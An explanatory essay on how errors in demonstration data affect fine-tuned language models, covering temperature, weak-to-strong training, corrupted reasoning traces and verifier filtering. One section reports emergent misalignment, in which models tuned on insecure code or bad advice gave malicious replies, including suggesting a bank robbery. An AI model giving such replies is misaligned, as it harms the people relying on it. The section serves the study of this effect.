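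Their temperature formula instead divides the probabilities by τ and then applies softmax, so at τ = 0.5 the scattered dataset would give an accuracy of 40% rather than 90%. Both formulas select the most likely answer as τ approaches 0, which is the case their proofs rely on.

According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), low temperature removes demonstrators' errors as long as the errors are uncorrelated. That condition may not hold when another model writes the demonstrations. In all ten comparisons in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), switching on a model's reasoning mode made two independently sampled wrong answers more likely to match. Reasoning models may be more accurate demonstrators, but a student that copies one could learn errors that a lower temperature won't remove.

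If the three right answers in the shared-error dataset differ only in wording, a developer could sample many complete solutions, extract the final number from each and take a vote. The right answers would then count as one, with a share of 0.6, and the vote would be correct. Voting fails when the wrong number has the largest share, and taking more samples then makes a wrong result more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most of a set of hard science problems.

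Accuracy also depends on how errors are spread across prompts. With an error rate of 0.2, picking the most likely answer gives 100% accuracy if errors occur at random and equally often on every prompt, but only 80% if the demonstrator always fails on one fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. Sampling at temperature 1 gives 80% in both cases.

### Temperature on tokens

The calculations above apply temperature to complete answers, whereas language models usually apply it to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two are not equivalent. The probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that could follow from it. Token-level temperature raises this sum to a power, while temperature on whole answers raises each answer's probability to a power before adding.

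Applying temperature to each token instead of to whole answers can change which answer the model favors. Suppose the three right answers in the shared-error dataset are "7 × 8 = 56", "7 × 8 is 56" and "7 times 8 is 56", and the wrong one is "54". Only the right answers start with "7", so the first token is "7" with probability 0.6 and "5" with probability 0.4. A token-level temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16 before they are normalized, so the model starts with "7", and answers correctly, about 69% of the time. Its accuracy is 43% when the same temperature applies to whole answers. Always choosing the most likely token gives 100% accuracy, compared with 0% for always choosing the most likely whole answer.

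Picking the likeliest token at each step can also do worse than picking the likeliest complete answer. Suppose the correct answer, "56", has a share of 0.4 and six wrong answers, all starting with "7", have 0.1 each. The likeliest complete answer is "56", but the likeliest first token is "7", with a total share of 0.6, and every answer that starts with it is wrong. Scattered errors can therefore act like a shared error if they start with the same token.

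Sampling whole answers from a sharpened distribution takes more computation, since a model can't list every possible answer and rescale their probabilities. Karan and Du approximate this sampling by repeatedly rewriting the answer from a randomly chosen point and using the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. Setting the temperature in an ordinary text generator doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution over whole answers.

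### What changes with limited data

Real datasets often have only one demonstration per prompt. The lowest possible loss is then zero, which the model reaches by giving every demonstrated answer a probability of 1. A model that does this gives the wrong answer at any temperature on a training prompt whose demonstration is wrong. Its accuracy on new prompts depends on which patterns it has learned.

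If the demonstrator occasionally mistypes a digit, nothing in the prompt indicates when. A model can learn that such slips occur, but it can reproduce a particular one only by memorising that example. It can, however, predict systematic errors from the prompt. Zhu and Choi found a habit of omitting DISTINCT in their database queries, which a model can apply equally well to new questions. More data helps the model average out random slips, but also makes the systematic rule easier to learn.

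*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, lost little accuracy when label errors were artificial but much more when they were realistic and depended on the input. In their maths experiments, Misra and colleagues corrupted solutions in patterned ways, and accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted solutions rose from zero to 100%.

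Even random errors can hurt accuracy when data are scarce. If a task has two possible labels and 40% are flipped at random, the correct label is still more likely, so unlimited data would let the model choose correctly every time. But a 60–40 split is hard to detect in a small sample. In the same 2026 study of noise, flipping 20% of the labels on a review-classification task lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 91.3% to 90.7%, while flipping 40% lowered it to 75.5%.

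In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, after replacing 5% of the sums with random ones. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of the corrupted examples, although it had seen only wrong sums for them. After about step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong sums. At the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly but still answered new additions almost perfectly.

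The internal activations suggest how both could be true. Even when the model had memorised a wrong sum, an intermediate layer often contained the correct first digit, which the last layers then replaced with the wrong one. The memorised errors therefore behaved like exceptions to a rule that the model continued to use. This is close to the most favourable case, because the error rate was low and the errors were purely random. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the error rate rises.

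### Early stopping and model size

If a model learns the rule before it memorises the exceptions, stopping early should help. In the addition experiment, stopping at step 4,000 would have prevented nearly all the memorised errors but made little difference on new problems. Models also don't always learn the rule first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small two-layer networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. When every update used the whole training set, the networks initially fitted random wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones.

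Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs, plus pictures of cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. The cars made up 20% of the training set. Small or shallow networks eventually became worse at telling cats from dogs in new pictures as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks showed almost no such decline and performed best after they had fitted all the random labels. The pattern also appeared when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. These were image classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models, but they count against a general rule of stopping training before the model fits the errors.

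Network size has a similar effect in Liu and Lu's experiments. A network too small to memorise every wrong label often predicted the true label even for corrupted examples, with reduced confidence that reflected the share of errors. It behaved somewhat like the π = q solution. As size increased, performance on new problems worsened around the point where the network could just fit all the labels, then improved again in larger networks, which could learn the rule and also memorise the exceptions. This pattern is known as double descent.

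A large network's weights may even contain the correct rule when its output is often wrong. Liu and Lu took a network trained on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong and kept only a single repeating pattern in the weights of each unit. The reduced network answered almost every new problem correctly, although the original's output was badly corrupted. This method relied on knowing the exact mathematical form of the solution, which is not known for most tasks.

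Early stopping can also help by limiting how far a good model moves towards a less accurate demonstrator. The model that started at 90% was still at 88% after one step towards its 80% accurate demonstrator. But a model that started at 60% would miss most of the benefit if training stopped equally early. To know when to stop, a developer needs held-out answers that are correct. If the held-out demonstrations come from the same flawed source, the expected loss on them is also lowest at π = q, so monitoring it does not keep the model from learning the demonstrator's errors. There is also little reason to expect early stopping to remove a systematic error that is as easy to learn as the correct rule.

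### Long answers and accumulating errors

Most of the tokens in a long wrong solution may be correct. For example, Misra and colleagues' corrupted solution ends with a wrong total of 72 students, but its first step is correct. SFT reinforces the correct step, the wrong step and the wrong total alike, because every token has the same weight in the loss.

Training on a wrong solution can therefore teach something useful. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes such solutions as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 wrong solutions improved a model's reasoning about as much as 50 right ones. With so few examples, much of the benefit probably came from the format and style of the solutions. The steps after a mistake are more ambiguous because they may be valid given the wrong number before them, but they also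 train the model to carry on instead of noticing and correcting the mistake.

Small errors add up over many steps. Suppose a demonstrator makes a mistake in 1% of steps, the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the answer. For a solution with 50 steps, the probability of getting everything right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

A model that copies the demonstrator exactly (π = q) therefore makes an error in 1% of steps and gets only 60.5% of solutions right, as the demonstrator does.

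A model that copies imperfectly can do worse than the demonstrator. If it adds another 1% of mistakes per step, its accuracy falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Foster and colleagues show that, with the logarithmic loss used in SFT, the number of demonstrations needed to get within a given distance of the demonstrator's accuracy need not grow with length if the total reward has a fixed maximum, as binary reward does. Classical theory was too pessimistic for this loss. It suggested that the extra loss in reward could grow with the square of the number of steps, because one deviation leads to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The newer result assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator and that longer tasks do not require a more complex set of candidate policies. It limits the gap between the model and the demonstrator but doesn't reduce the 39.5% error rate they share.

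The figure of 60.5% correct solutions depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A 1% error rate over 50 steps means an average of half an error per solution. If errors always come in groups of five, only 10% of solutions contain any, so 90% are correct. If no solution contains more than one error, half are correct.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula as a simplified model and then test its assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When they inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. If a single mistake spoils the solution and 1% is the error rate up to the first mistake, this effect doesn't change the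 60.5%. But accuracy also fell over time when the record contained no mistakes, which would lower the figure. *LongProc* (2025) also found that error rates per item usually rose with the length of the output. Models that check their work could do better than the formula predicts, since they may correct a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

Lowering the temperature can also remove most of the accumulated errors if they are random. Suppose each of the 50 steps has a right option with probability 0.99 and a wrong option with probability 0.01. Squaring the probabilities lowers the error rate per step to about 0.01% and raises accuracy over the full solution from 60.5% to 99.5%. Because the steps are independent, the result is the same whether the temperature applies to each step or to the whole solution. But if the demonstrator makes the same mistake more than half the time at just one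 of the 50 steps, always choosing the most likely option makes every solution wrong.

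## What have experiments with wrong demonstrations found?

With unlimited data, a model trained with SFT should make the same mistakes as its demonstrator, at the same rate. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training models on data with known errors. Some models were clearly more accurate than their training data, and others got almost everything wrong. Differences in the error rate alone account for little of this range.

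### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. To imitate a future in which people must supervise models that outperform them, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels.

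Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right on 56.6% of pictures. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

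The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language tasks with two possible labels each, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

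Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the students should have imitated their supervisors perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The students were trained on limited data, and there are signs that further training would have brought them closer to their supervisors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had been trained on every example once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels captured only about a third of that gain. This fits the earlier argument that held-out data from a flawed source are a poor guide to when to stop.

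Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller model when data are limited.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the kind of error matters. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for science questions from the SciQ dataset. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the error rate the same, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a limited supervisor. The student recovered roughly that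 supervisor's accuracy, which means it averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

Each question in this experiment had only one wrong label, so the errors could not be scattered over different wrong answers to the same question. Their effect depended on whether they followed a pattern across questions. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

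Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, reduced the copying. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help on every task, and it made smaller students slightly worse.

These experiments may be unusually favourable because the pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, so the large models had probably already learned much of what they needed. Human errors might also be easier for students to imitate than a small model's errors. Later theory supports some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and that too much training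 overfits the weak labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt found a similar pattern with demonstrations. SFT on unreliable demonstrations produced a model better than the supervisor but worse than one trained on correct data.

### Chess models that beat their sources

Lowering the temperature should make a model more accurate than its demonstrators when the demonstrators make different errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on game records from Lichess, leaving out all games by players rated above 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, depending on the model. The models saw only the written moves and the result, not the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game where it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

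At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the likeliest output, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. They therefore played better than any player in their training data, which is a stricter standard than playing better than the average player. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating.

Lowering the 1,000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly make reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, each in a different way.

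To explain why the 1,500 model did not improve in the same way, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1,500 player is not like a 2,000 player who does so. The errors left at the higher level would then be ones that many players share, which a lower temperature can't remove. They support this with the finding that players chose less varied moves as the rating limit rose. The evidence is thin because it compares only three datasets and covers only positions that occur often, mainly in openings and endgames. Less varied moves could also mean that the players more often agreed on the right one. Chess also isn't a binary task, because most moves change the chance of winning without being simply right or wrong.

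### Reasoning traces with errors in them

A demonstration for a mathematics problem may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a trace, before the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, examined which parts of a trace have to be right. They collected 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length and often goes back to check its work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally gives much shorter solutions, on these traces and on damaged versions of them. For one comparison, they trained on an equal number of QwQ's traces that led to wrong answers.

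| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces, 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces, 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
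| Correct traces, all steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Training only on wrong answers raised the model's average score on four tests by 6.4 points, compared with 9.6 for correct ones. The 3.2-point difference is uncertain because 2.5 points of it come from one small test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the model trained on wrong answers solved three fewer of the 30 problems.

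The results with random digits agree well with the theory of likelier answers. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. The errors are scattered, so a model that favours the likeliest digit should still choose correctly. If every digit is random, all ten have probability 0.1 and the data contain no information about which is right. Accuracy duly fell by only 4.3 points with 70% corruption, then collapsed when all the digits were random.

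Shuffling the reasoning steps did more harm than giving the wrong answer. A model trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It learned almost nothing useful, even though the final written solution in each demonstration was still correct. Training on wrong-answer traces improved the model a good deal, so a check of final answers would have selected the less useful traces.

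Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of reasoning matters and its content hardly does. That claim is too strong for the digits, given the collapse at 100%. The wrong traces may also have been sound apart from a single error.

*Shape of Thought* tested smaller models and added a comparison with solutions written by people. Its researchers had a larger Gemma model attempt problems many times and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17% and 19% after training on correct human solutions, and both scored 23% after training on model-written solutions. For Gemma-2-2B, even the model-written solutions with wrong answers beat the human ones through most of training. The researchers attribute this to models learning more easily from text that resembles their own. As evidence, they report that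 the training loss started lower on model-written solutions and that having a language model paraphrase the human solutions improved results.

Right solutions were clearly better training data than wrong ones for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The three student models solved almost none of these puzzles before training. After training on about 7,000 solutions, they solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles when the solutions were right and 16% to 21% when they were wrong. The researchers had discarded any solutions that broke the puzzle's rules, so a model could still learn from the wrong ones which moves are allowed and how to search.

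### Varying the share of wrong demonstrations

The simplest comparison is between datasets with no wrong demonstrations and datasets with nothing else.

| Study and task | Student | Before SFT | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, four mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| *Shape of Thought*, Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | near 0% | 36% | 16% |
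| *Shape of Thought*, Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | near 0% | 38% | 21% |
| *Shape of Thought*, Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | near 0% | 34% | 18% |
| Misra and colleagues, GSM8K | OLMo-2-1B | 22.0% (one attempt) | 43.6% (two attempts) | 13.8% (two attempts) |

The last row comes from the experiment with deliberately corrupted school mathematics solutions. Misra and colleagues counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, except in the starting figure, which is therefore not directly comparable with the others. Average accuracy declined steadily as they raised the corrupted share from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each average covers 36 ways of corrupting the data, which differ in the type of mistake, whether it comes in the first or last equation, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both are wrong. Accuracy varied widely among these configurations, and the worst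 was 43.57 points below the model trained on correct data, which means that it solved almost no problems.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a much more capable model, at five error rates. Each dataset contained 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. For all but code, they compared obviously wrong answers with subtly wrong ones. The fine-tuned models then answered 100 new questions at temperature 0, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of code and law answers judged poor or dangerous.

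| Wrong share of training data | Code | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 41% | 10% |
| 90% | 49% | 90% | 85% |

GPT-4o was wrong much less often than its training data until 90% of the legal examples were wrong. This pattern is consistent with a model giving its most likely answer when most errors are scattered. But GPT-4o already gave acceptable answers to every legal question before fine-tuning, and it saw each training example only once, so fine-tuning may not have changed it much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

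The paper's summary of its results is less reliable than its tables. The abstract says that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically degrade" performance, while the results section calls the effect of the same amount insignificant. The counts of acceptable answers for code and law support the results section, but finer grades show a loss at every error rate. GPT-4o gave 78 excellent legal answers before fine-tuning and 9 after training on data that were 90% correct. The fine-tuning examples may have been plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers, in which case even fully correct data would have lowered this count.

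In mathematics, the effect of mixing in wrong traces may depend on how hard the problem is. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference overall between training on correct traces and training on a mixture. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on correct traces scored 4.78% higher, but on a harder subset of the exam, the one trained on the mixture scored 1.66% higher. The paper attributes this to useful exploration in wrong attempts at hard problems. However, the 1.66% difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially on part of such a short test.

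The severity of the errors can matter as much as their number. *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025) compared training data at four levels of damage. At one of the milder levels, the reasoning was intact and only the last steps contained numerical errors. Accuracy after ordinary SFT fell from 76.5% at the first level to 0.4% at the fourth. Like the result with all-random digits, this shows that a capable model's existing knowledge doesn't protect it from every dataset.

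### Effects outside the trained task

Wrong demonstrations can also change how a model behaves on unrelated prompts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

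Wang and colleagues then varied the share of wrong examples in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, and when 75% of the code was insecure. Activity associated with a "toxic persona" inside the model rose when only 5% of the examples were wrong, although the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some malicious. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the wrong answers and so lowers the loss, but the character also affects replies on other subjects. Their case is fairly strong, because increasing the "toxic persona" activity in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

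Training on wrong data seems well established as a cause of misalignment, but there is no single safe share of wrong data, because the threshold varies between studies. Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment from insecure code, even when it made up 90% of the data. With subtly wrong financial advice, 38.9% of replies were misaligned when 90% of the data was wrong, 5% at 75% and none at 50%. They tested at temperature 0, where the model gives only its most likely reply, so they could have missed misaligned replies that it would give occasionally. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in all four models tested, at rates between 16.67% and 35%, while training on good data rarely caused it.

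Misalignment caused by wrong demonstrations can also be easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Why the harm varies so much

The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong traces did no harm compared with no training, but was slightly worse than training on correct traces. On legal questions, GPT-4o had already reached the highest score the judge's pass mark could show before fine-tuning, so any change in that measure had to be a decline. The same wrong demonstrations can improve a weak model and damage a strong one, as the gradient calculation for a single prompt predicted.

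A model's existing abilities also affect which parts of a demonstration it learns. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on one of its four tests before any fine-tuning, so it could already do most of the mathematics and mainly had to learn to reason for longer. The students in the Countdown experiment started with almost no ability to solve the puzzles, and correct demonstrations produced about twice the accuracy of wrong ones. Burns and colleagues' results support this, since the students that had learned most in pretraining copied the fewest errors.

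Prior knowledge offers less protection when the errors follow a rule. The errors in QwQ's wrong traces probably vary from one trace to the next, whereas Misra and colleagues' program made the same type of mistake at the same place in every corrupted solution. This may be why their results were so much worse, though their model was also far smaller. No experiment has compared the two kinds of error in the same model on long reasoning traces. The closest evidence is Burns and colleagues' comparison of random and predictable labels.

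The effect of an error may also depend on how far it spreads through the solution. *Shape of Thought* cites work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are highly sensitive to logical errors that corrupt every later step. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between random digits and shuffled steps.

A model learns format and style from demonstrations as well as facts, and these can affect its accuracy in opposite directions. Li and colleagues also trained their model on about 4,600 short worked solutions from NuminaMath. This lowered its accuracy on one test from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas training on the long traces with wrong answers raised it to 88.6%. The datasets' error rates would not have predicted which one helped the model.

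Misra and colleagues further isolated the effect of format. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems. The model reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The eight examples showed the model how to lay out its reasoning and mark its answer, but they could not have taught it arithmetic. When the eight sums were correct, the model reached 60.9%. There is no good reason for wrong sums to work better, so differences of this size may be partly luck.

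When SFT was the last stage of training, models fine-tuned on wrong sums scored up to 16.5 points lower than models fine-tuned on correct ones. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT reduced the largest gap to about one point. On GSM8K, after reinforcement learning, the model that started from the worst of the corrupted datasets was only 1.8 points behind the one that started from correct solutions. A team that plans to follow SFT with training on a reliable reward can therefore accept errors that would do more harm in a model it deploys straight after SFT.

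## How do filtering and reward weighting compare with training on everything?

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model only on the demonstrations that a verifier accepts. A verifier is a test, program, model or person that labels answers right or wrong. Reward-weighted fine-tuning instead multiplies each demonstration's log-probability by a function of its reward. With a perfect verifier and unlimited data, filtering removes every error. In experiments with language models, filtering helped on some datasets and hurt on others. When it hurt, it was often because the rejected demonstrations also contained something useful.

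### Filtering as a binary weight

If each demonstration's weight is its binary reward, the objective for one prompt is

Σ_y q(y|x) · r(x,y) · log π(y|x) = (1 − ε) · Σ_y q⁺(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Wrong answers contribute nothing because their reward is 0, and right answers have a total probability of 1 − ε. The sum on the right-hand side is the SFT objective for the right demonstrations alone. The objectives for filtering and binary weighting therefore differ only by the factor 1 − ε, which doesn't change the best policy. That policy is q⁺, the demonstrator's distribution over right answers, for the same reason that q is the best policy in ordinary SFT.

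In the earlier example, the demonstrations were 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and only B was wrong. After filtering, the best policy gives A 86% of the time and C 14%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and the ratio of A to C stays at 6 to 1, as in the demonstrations.

The factor 1 − ε changes the size of the updates. If 30 demonstrations in a batch of 100 have a weight of 0 and the program still divides by 100, the update is 30% smaller than the average over the 70 correct ones. A higher learning rate makes up for this. Filtering saves computation because the model never processes the rejected answers.

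### A lower bound on accuracy

Filtered training maximises a log-likelihood, while the real goal is the expected reward, J. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two with an inequality from older work on reinforcement learning. Let μ(y|x) be the distribution that produced the data. This is q if a demonstrator wrote the answers, or the model's own distribution if the model did. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

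J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) = E_μ[(π/μ) · r]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π/μ, and assuming that r is never negative, we get

J(π) ≥ E_μ[r · (1 + log π − log μ)] = E_μ[r · log π] + constant

The constant is E_μ[r · (1 − log μ)], which does not depend on π. The other term is the reward-weighted log-likelihood, so filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on accuracy.

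When π = μ, the bound and J both equal 1 − ε, so any policy with a higher filtered likelihood than μ is more accurate than μ. The bound and J also have the same gradient at π = μ, so when a model trains on its own filtered answers, its first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the data. At π = q⁺, the true accuracy is 1, but the bound is (1 − ε) · (1 − log(1 − ε)), which is 0.95 at a 30% error rate and 0.33 at a 90% error rate.

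Training on everything adds a second term for the wrong demonstrations:

E_μ[log π] = E_μ[r · log π] + E_μ[(1 − r) · log π]

The derivation does not justify the second term, which grows as wrong answers become more probable. Because log-probabilities are never positive, adding the term still leaves a lower bound on J, but this bound is generally below J even at π = μ, so the guarantee of improvement is lost. The unfiltered likelihood rose throughout the training of the model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 80% as it imitated its demonstrator.

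### Exponential weights

Another common choice of weight is exp(r/β), where β is a positive number. A wrong demonstration then has a weight of 1 and a right one has a weight of exp(1/β). The share of the total weight that belongs to wrong demonstrations is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε) · exp(1/β))

When 20% of demonstrations are wrong, they make up 8.4% of the weight at β = 1 and 3.3% at β = 0.5. Reward weighting approaches filtering as β approaches 0, and ordinary SFT as β grows.

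Exponential weights give the exact solution when the goal is to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from the demonstrator q. The optimal policy is then proportional to q · exp(r/β), by the same derivation that produced the log-ratio reward. A developer who chooses these weights therefore accepts some wrong answers to stay closer to the demonstrator. That is a poor choice if the labels are perfect, but if the verifier is unreliable, it at least keeps some weight on right answers that the verifier mistakenly rejected.

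Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect on the relative sizes of exponential weights. Scoring wrong answers 1 and right ones 2, instead of 0 and 1, multiplies every exponential weight by the same factor. Under plain reward weighting, the same change would turn a filter that removes wrong answers into a mild preference for right ones, with 11% of the weight on wrong answers when the error rate is 20%.

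### From reward-weighted regression to rejection sampling

Qin and Springenberg trace reward-weighted regression, which weights a log-likelihood by reward, to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Peters and Schaal in 2007. Later versions for language models mostly train on the model's own answers and use binary rewards.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) has a model write one reasoned answer per question and trains on the correct ones. For questions the model gets wrong, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. STaR restarts from the original pretrained model in every round (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*), whereas RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) continues from the current model. RAFT samples several answers per prompt and keeps those with the highest reward. ReST (2023) and ReST-EM (2024) also alternate between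 generating answers and training on the good ones. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a general method of alternating between two such steps. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) groups these methods as reinforced fine-tuning, and others call them rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Repeated filtering can correct errors that remain after one round. Qin and Springenberg imagine a machine with two arms, where the right arm always gives a reward of 1 and the left arm gives 1 only half the time. The data contain equal numbers of pulls on each. Keeping only the successful pulls leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones, so the filtered policy pulls the right arm two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, compared with 3/4 in the original data and 1 for always pulling the right arm. If the new policy generates its own data and filters again, its average reward rises to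 0.90, then to about 0.94 after a third round. Qin and Springenberg propose importance-weighted SFT, which reaches the best policy in this example without new data.

### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose a verifier accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The error rate among the accepted demonstrations is

ε′ = ε·f / (ε·f + (1 − ε)·s)

Filtering with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones reduces an error rate of 30% to 8.7% and keeps 69% of the demonstrations. Exponential weighting with the same verifier at β = 1 leaves 18.4% of the weight on wrong answers.

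Filtering with the same verifier is much less reliable when most answers are wrong, which is when the demonstrator most needs correction. If the demonstrator gets 80% of hard problems wrong, then 47% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

These figures are based on the assumption that the verifier's mistakes are random, but a faulty answer key, or a majority vote that favours a shared error, rejects every correct answer to the same prompt. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that, in repeated samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, wrong answers were rare and varied on some problems. On others, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which a majority vote could accept.

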